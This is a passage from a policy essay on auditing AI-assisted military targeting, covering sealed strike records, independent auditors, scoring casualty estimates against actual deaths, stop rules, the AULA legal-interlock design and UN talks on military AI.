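The auditor could also give a closed file to three other officers without telling them the decision. If all three would have refused the strike, it deserves a closer look. If they disagree, the case may be hard, or the file may leave out something important. But officers in the same force can share a bad standard, so the auditor should sometimes include humanitarian lawyers or officers from other countries.

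People's stated reasons, like those of language models, may not be their real ones. A commander could copy the same polished paragraphs into every form. An auditor could not detect this from one form but might by comparing a hundred, especially if the decisions changed while the wording stayed the same.

### An auditor who can publish or halt

Reporters and monitoring groups often know the outcome of a strike but not the estimate. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine internal records, but the Defense Department disputed the inspector general's recommendations on civilian harm and left them unresolved. An effective auditor would need staff with security clearances, the right to choose which files to examine, and the authority to publish findings without the armed force's permission. A legislature would probably have to create such a body, because few armed forces would give an outsider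 these powers voluntarily.

The auditor would also need access to the companies that supply the software. Human Rights Watch lists secrecy rules and companies' proprietary secrets among the reasons users may be unable to question a system's output. The best time to deal with this is before a government buys the system, because a government that has already built its targeting around one company's product is in a weak position to demand the logs. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* treats auditability and incident reporting as part of buying military AI, and offers five questions for governments to ask before they sign a contract.

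If the auditor had to approve each strike, it would become part of the chain of command and share responsibility for the decisions it was supposed to check. It would stay more independent if it instead had the power to halt the use of a tool or a type of strike until the force had fixed a fault. For example, it could forbid an attack on any building until someone had checked its target record against a recent image.

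### What AI could check

Software could help with much of an audit. Current language models can read thousands of files, including their prose passages, and conventional programs can do the calculations.

| Check | What the software would compare | What a person would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | The file with the list of required steps | Decide whether an emergency excused the gap |
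| Old imagery | The date of each image with the time limit | Find out what has changed on the ground |
| Arithmetic | The reported estimate with a fresh calculation | Question the information that went into it |
| No-strike conflicts | The aimpoint with the no-strike list and public maps | Establish whether the place has lost its protection |
| Unlike treatment of like cases | Similar files with different decisions | Decide which decision was wrong, if either was |

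Finding similar strikes that were judged differently is the hardest of these tasks. Two strikes can look the same in the files but differ in something that nobody wrote down, such as a warning from an informant. The software should therefore present each pair as a question to the officers involved, who may have had a good reason for the difference.

An auditor can test the software by planting faults in copies of old files. If the software finds 36 of 40 planted faults, or 90%, and also finds 90 real ones, there are probably about 100 real faults in total, and it has missed about ten. But this estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, since a program that spots old images well may still miss a false label in a new record.

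None of these checks determines whether destroying the rockets justified four casualties. A program could report what most commanders decided in similar cases, or what a panel of lawyers would probably say, but these are facts about people's judgments, which could be wrong.

Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for proportionality into targeting systems. They want people to be able to examine a system's reasoning and audit every stage, from developing the target to assessing the result. An armed force could run all five checks in the table without first settling whether such safeguards can be built.

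### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some files secret. An image may reveal what a satellite can see, and the enemy may kill an informant whose report is in the file. A digest reveals neither the satellite's capabilities nor the informant's identity, and auditors with clearances can read the file without publishing it. They could still tell the public that 200 strikes each had a stated 5% chance of killing a civilian and that 20 of them killed one.

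Publishing the reasons is riskier. If an enemy learned that commanders refuse to bomb a rocket store when they expect more than ten casualties, it could put more families beside each store. An auditor might have to wait until the end of a war to release the reasons. The scores for the casualty estimates could still be published during the war, because they reveal how well planners predict harm but not how much they will accept.

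Coalitions make it harder for auditors to see the intelligence behind a damage estimate. The Dutch relied on American intelligence for the Hawija strike, so a Dutch auditor would have needed American permission to see why planners expected so little damage. Governments could agree on access before they join a coalition. If an ally refuses, the country dropping the bombs should at least know that nobody will be able to audit its judgment.

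In some strikes, a crew under fire has no time to fill in a form. The crew could record a spoken explanation and complete the file afterwards, with a separate seal showing which parts were added later. But many strikes are planned days ahead, and militaries choose some of the time pressure in modern targeting. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tested a prototype called ASGARD, which its promoters said could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a force may not create time pressure by choosing a faster method and then use that pressure to excuse skipping precautions.

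Dorsey and Moffett report that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour in the war with Iran. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, keeping up would take 167 people working without a break. A force could employ that many reviewers, attack fewer targets, or accept that nobody will look at most of them properly. A commander can't think about the reasons any faster when a program produces more targets, even if software can fill in the record at almost any speed.

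### Gaming and legal exposure

People who know they are being scored may try to improve the score without improving their work. The Brier score removes one way to do this, because analysts get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an analyst believes there is a 20% chance of a death and writes 20%, their expected score is 0.16. If they write 5% to help get the strike approved, it is 0.1825, which is worse.

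A force could still manipulate its score in other ways. It could improve its average by adding hundreds of strikes on empty desert, where "nobody will die" is an easy prediction. It could also count dead civilians as fighters, or do most of its bombing in places that investigators can't reach. An auditor can counter these tactics by comparing strikes of the same type, choosing the sample at random and relying on outside evidence about the dead. It would also help to keep promotions independent of the score, because analysts who fear for their careers have more reason to dispute every investigator's findings.

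A more serious objection is that a written estimate could expose the commander to prosecution. If a commander writes that there is a 20% chance of killing thirty people, and thirty people die, a prosecutor might later use that estimate as evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the commander to write as little as possible. The record could also protect the commander, since the legal test is what they reasonably expected, and a record of careful work is good evidence for the defence. But this will not reassure a commander who suspects that their decision was wrong.

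Aviation offers a partial solution. Accident investigators in many countries work separately from prosecutors, and pilots who report honest mistakes often receive some protection from punishment. An armed force could promise not to punish an analyst for an honest estimate that turned out badly, but it could not promise the same for deliberate or reckless attacks on civilians, because states have a duty to investigate war crimes. The people with the most to hide would therefore still have a reason to keep poor records. To weaken that incentive, the auditor could treat every missing file as a failure and publish the number for each command.

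### Audits of an unlawful campaign

Good audits could also make a bad war look respectable. Dorsey and Moffett warn that discussing fixes such as better data and "more oversight" can leave the underlying way of fighting unchallenged. They want people to ask what made a strike possible, as well as whether it was legal.

The scoring method shows that they have a point. Suppose a force carries out 10,000 strikes, each with a stated 5% chance of killing a civilian, and 500 of them do. At least 500 civilians are dead, and the force's estimates are perfectly calibrated. They would be calibrated even if the war were an illegal invasion or each target were worth almost nothing, and the government could still announce that independent auditors had confirmed their accuracy.

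An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the total number of dead beside every score, stating that it has not judged the legality of the war, and resigning in public if the government hides its findings. A government will still be able to quote the flattering parts, but an audit also creates evidence for critics of the war, who have very little when the files stay closed. An auditor that may inspect the files but never publish seems worse than no auditor, because the government gets the benefit of an audit while the public learns nothing.

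### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Human Rights Watch makes the broadest demand, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states met several conditions, including reliable and traceable systems, meaningful human control and openness about how AI affects civilians. Human Rights Watch also wants states to develop common good practice on auditing, reporting and review after an attack. These demands overlap with most of the six requirements, but they do not include scoring casualty estimates against actual deaths. Without that scoring, a force could trace every output and still not know whether its 5% estimates should be 15%.

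A moratorium would stop the harm from bad software while states worked out the rules. But it would leave older problems unsolved, since the gunship crew in Kunduz and the planners in Hawija made their mistakes without AI. The case for sealed records and independent counts is equally strong when an analyst makes the estimate without AI.

Brian Hudson's commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus asks Congress to adopt a narrower civilian stop rule. Credible evidence of grave harm would trigger an automatic pause, but only for the AI system involved and only in comparable missions. Hudson compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed too often. He also reports that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. A defence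 bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and the choice of weapons, but it would not require such a pause.

A stop rule can work after a single disaster, which is a great advantage because nobody should have to wait for 200 strikes before asking how a school became a target. But it works only if somebody notices the harm, and people are much more likely to notice a destroyed school than a hundred strikes that each kill one or two people.

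A statistical trigger could cover those smaller cases. In the example of 200 strikes with a stated 5% risk, the rule might require a pause if at least 18 killed civilians. That would happen about 1% of the time if the estimates were right, and about 70% of the time if the true risk were 10%. Legislators would have to make clear that reaching 18 is a sign the estimates may be wrong, and that the rule does not permit 17 strikes that kill civilians, because officers have treated casualty limits as permission before.

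*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed design for a record, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register every AI system under a person or organisation legally responsible for it. In a defence force, officers would turn the rules of engagement and the mission plan into clauses that software can test. Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock checks the clauses and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a named commander. The interlock logs the verdict, the version of the rules and a digest of the input. For some types of attack, several officers would each have to give permission through separate interlocks, so one faulty or hacked component could not authorise force alone.

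Blycha and colleagues use a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as their worked example. The drone keeps checking its clauses when it loses radio contact and sends back its log when contact returns. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions.

AULA would provide much of what a sealed record with named approvers requires, but it would do much less to ensure that the inputs are true. The system would reject data whose digest or origin failed a check, but the outdated record for the school in Minab did come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so a check of its origin would not have caught the error. None of the nine practices that Blycha and colleagues list for defence forces involves comparing a casualty estimate with the number of people killed.

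Proportionality is also hard to write as a clause in advance. Software can easily apply "Deny the attack if the estimate exceeds ten", but this clause only limits casualties and ignores the target's value. "Refer the attack to a commander if the estimate exceeds zero" leaves the judgment to the commander, who may then receive hundreds of referrals a day.

The United Nations process is the only one of these efforts that involves most governments, and so far it has produced mainly talks. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 in December 2025 by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation objected that the resolution could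 lead to global governance of military AI. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges and requested a factual summary of them, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and information sharing. They did not agree on any, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, saw a chance to bring the scattered talks on military AI into one forum, but expected the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

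On 30 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, supported by 171 states, that provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI (Nguyen, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). The UN's disarmament research institute is also writing voluntary guidelines for the companies that build such systems (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The guidelines could help with access to software if they included a request that companies keep logs and open them to auditors.

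Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest how difficult binding rules would be. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources who said that in September American and Russian diplomats removed a draft requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. In November, states reached a weakened agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments that oppose such a requirement are unlikely to accept foreign audits of their weapons' reliability.

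A country could adopt the six requirements without waiting for the UN. Its commanders might want better estimates, or its parliament might make adoption a condition of buying AI systems. The larger military powers could refuse for years, but they would find it harder to claim that keeping such records is impossible once an ally was doing it.

### Judgments outside war

Many machine judgments trade harm to some people against benefit to others. Suppose a program sends a city's last free ambulance to a woman with chest pain, making a man who has fallen from a ladder wait. Most of the requirements apply here with little change. The ambulance service should save the details of both calls, the software version and the predicted risk to each patient before anyone knows the outcomes. Hospitals, not the service, should report those outcomes. With thousands of calls a month, an auditor could score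 the predictions much sooner than in a war, and patients' privacy would be easier to protect than military secrets.

The reasons for the weighing matter just as much. The program may be perfectly calibrated about who will die and still treat an old man's life as worth less than a young woman's. Someone has to state that choice openly so that patients and voters can object to it before the program goes into use. People living beside a military target almost never have that opportunity.

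Scoring is the one requirement that other moral judgments cannot always meet, because it needs many similar cases with observable outcomes. A program that advises a government whether to flood one valley to save a city may make that judgment only once. An auditor could still check the sealed record, the sources and the reasons, but could not tell from one flood whether a stated 5% chance of disaster was an honest estimate, a careless one, or a sound one followed by bad luck.
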